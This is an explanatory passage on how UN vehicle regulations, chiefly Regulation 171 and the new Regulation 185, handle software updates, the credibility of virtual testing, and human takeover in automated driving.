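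Under Regulation 171, the software that matters for approval has an identification number, so authorities can tell which version a car has. The number does not show whether a new version changes what drivers do. Repeating every human-in-the-loop test after every update would be impractical and, for many updates, pointless. Testers could instead run the old and new software through the same recorded situations, without participants, and compare when each version issues takeover requests, how hard it steers and where it fails. They would test the new version with people if the differences exceeded a limit set in advance. A recording is useful for this comparison only up to the moment when the driver would have acted differently with the new software.

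Those tests should include both newcomers and people who have used the old version. If only the experienced users had trouble, the new design might be sound but the change itself dangerous, and the manufacturer could explain the change clearly or introduce it gradually.

Deciding which updates matter is harder when a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to choosing a path. Engineers who change one rule in a conventional controller can often work out which situations the change affects, but retraining such a model could change its behaviour in any situation. In a paper for a UN working group in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns that people can see little of how these models make decisions and that their behaviour is hard to reproduce.

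The Netherlands proposed another approach the same month. Authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to reapprove a model after each update. This would let manufacturers fix dangerous faults quickly. But a well-run development process can still produce a system that confuses drivers, so the audit would need to check when the company repeats simulator tests with people.

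### What regulators ask of virtual evidence

Regulation 171 entered into force in September 2024. An annex sets out how a manufacturer should show that its simulations are credible enough to support an approval. The main steps are as follows:

1. State what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where its limits lie, and justify the difference from reality that the manufacturer is prepared to accept.
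2. Verify the software by looking for coding errors, estimating numerical errors and finding out which inputs affect the results most.
3. Validate the simulation by comparing it with physical tests, using measures such as detection rates, speeds and time to collision.
4. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins to allow for it.

The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook", along with the version of each tool, the origin of the data and the qualifications of the staff. The assessor can audit the handbook, run tests and ask for other tests to be repeated. The amount of scrutiny depends on how much the simulation influences the design and how serious the consequences of an error would be.

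The first step resembles choosing a margin in an equivalence test, and is clearly better than declaring a simulator valid because no significant difference was found. But most of the annex is only recommendations, and the manufacturer proposes the threshold. The annex also deals mainly with physical validity, since the models it recommends validating are those of the surroundings, the sensors and the vehicle. A company could show that its simulated car brakes like the real one without finding out whether people brake in the simulator as they do on the road.

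Authorities supplement simulation by auditing the manufacturer's documents and requiring tests on tracks and public roads. But these tests are too short to show how months of use affect a driver. UNECE also acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot yet directly detect when someone is looking at the road but has mentally disengaged.

The UN vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) states that the main regulation, No 185, will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object in the six months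 from 30 July.

The new rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers to run an audited safety management system and monitor their cars in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these measures and on a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) than on strict pass/fail tests. This avoids the false precision of a result such as 20 successes out of 20, but authorities need enough expertise to recognise a weak safety case.

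Some details of the regulation are still under discussion. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that the regulation sets some requirements without providing a way to assess them. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety body want to tighten the rules for returning control to a person. Under their proposals, the handover could finish only once the user was physically able to operate the controls and had responded appropriately. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the person was not driving safely. Timing a button press would no longer be enough to test such a system, because the simulator would have to reproduce several seconds in which the driver and the car share control.

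A separate UN project would let virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to base the project on the automated driving rules. The participants had not yet agreed on levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty or how large the safety margins should be.
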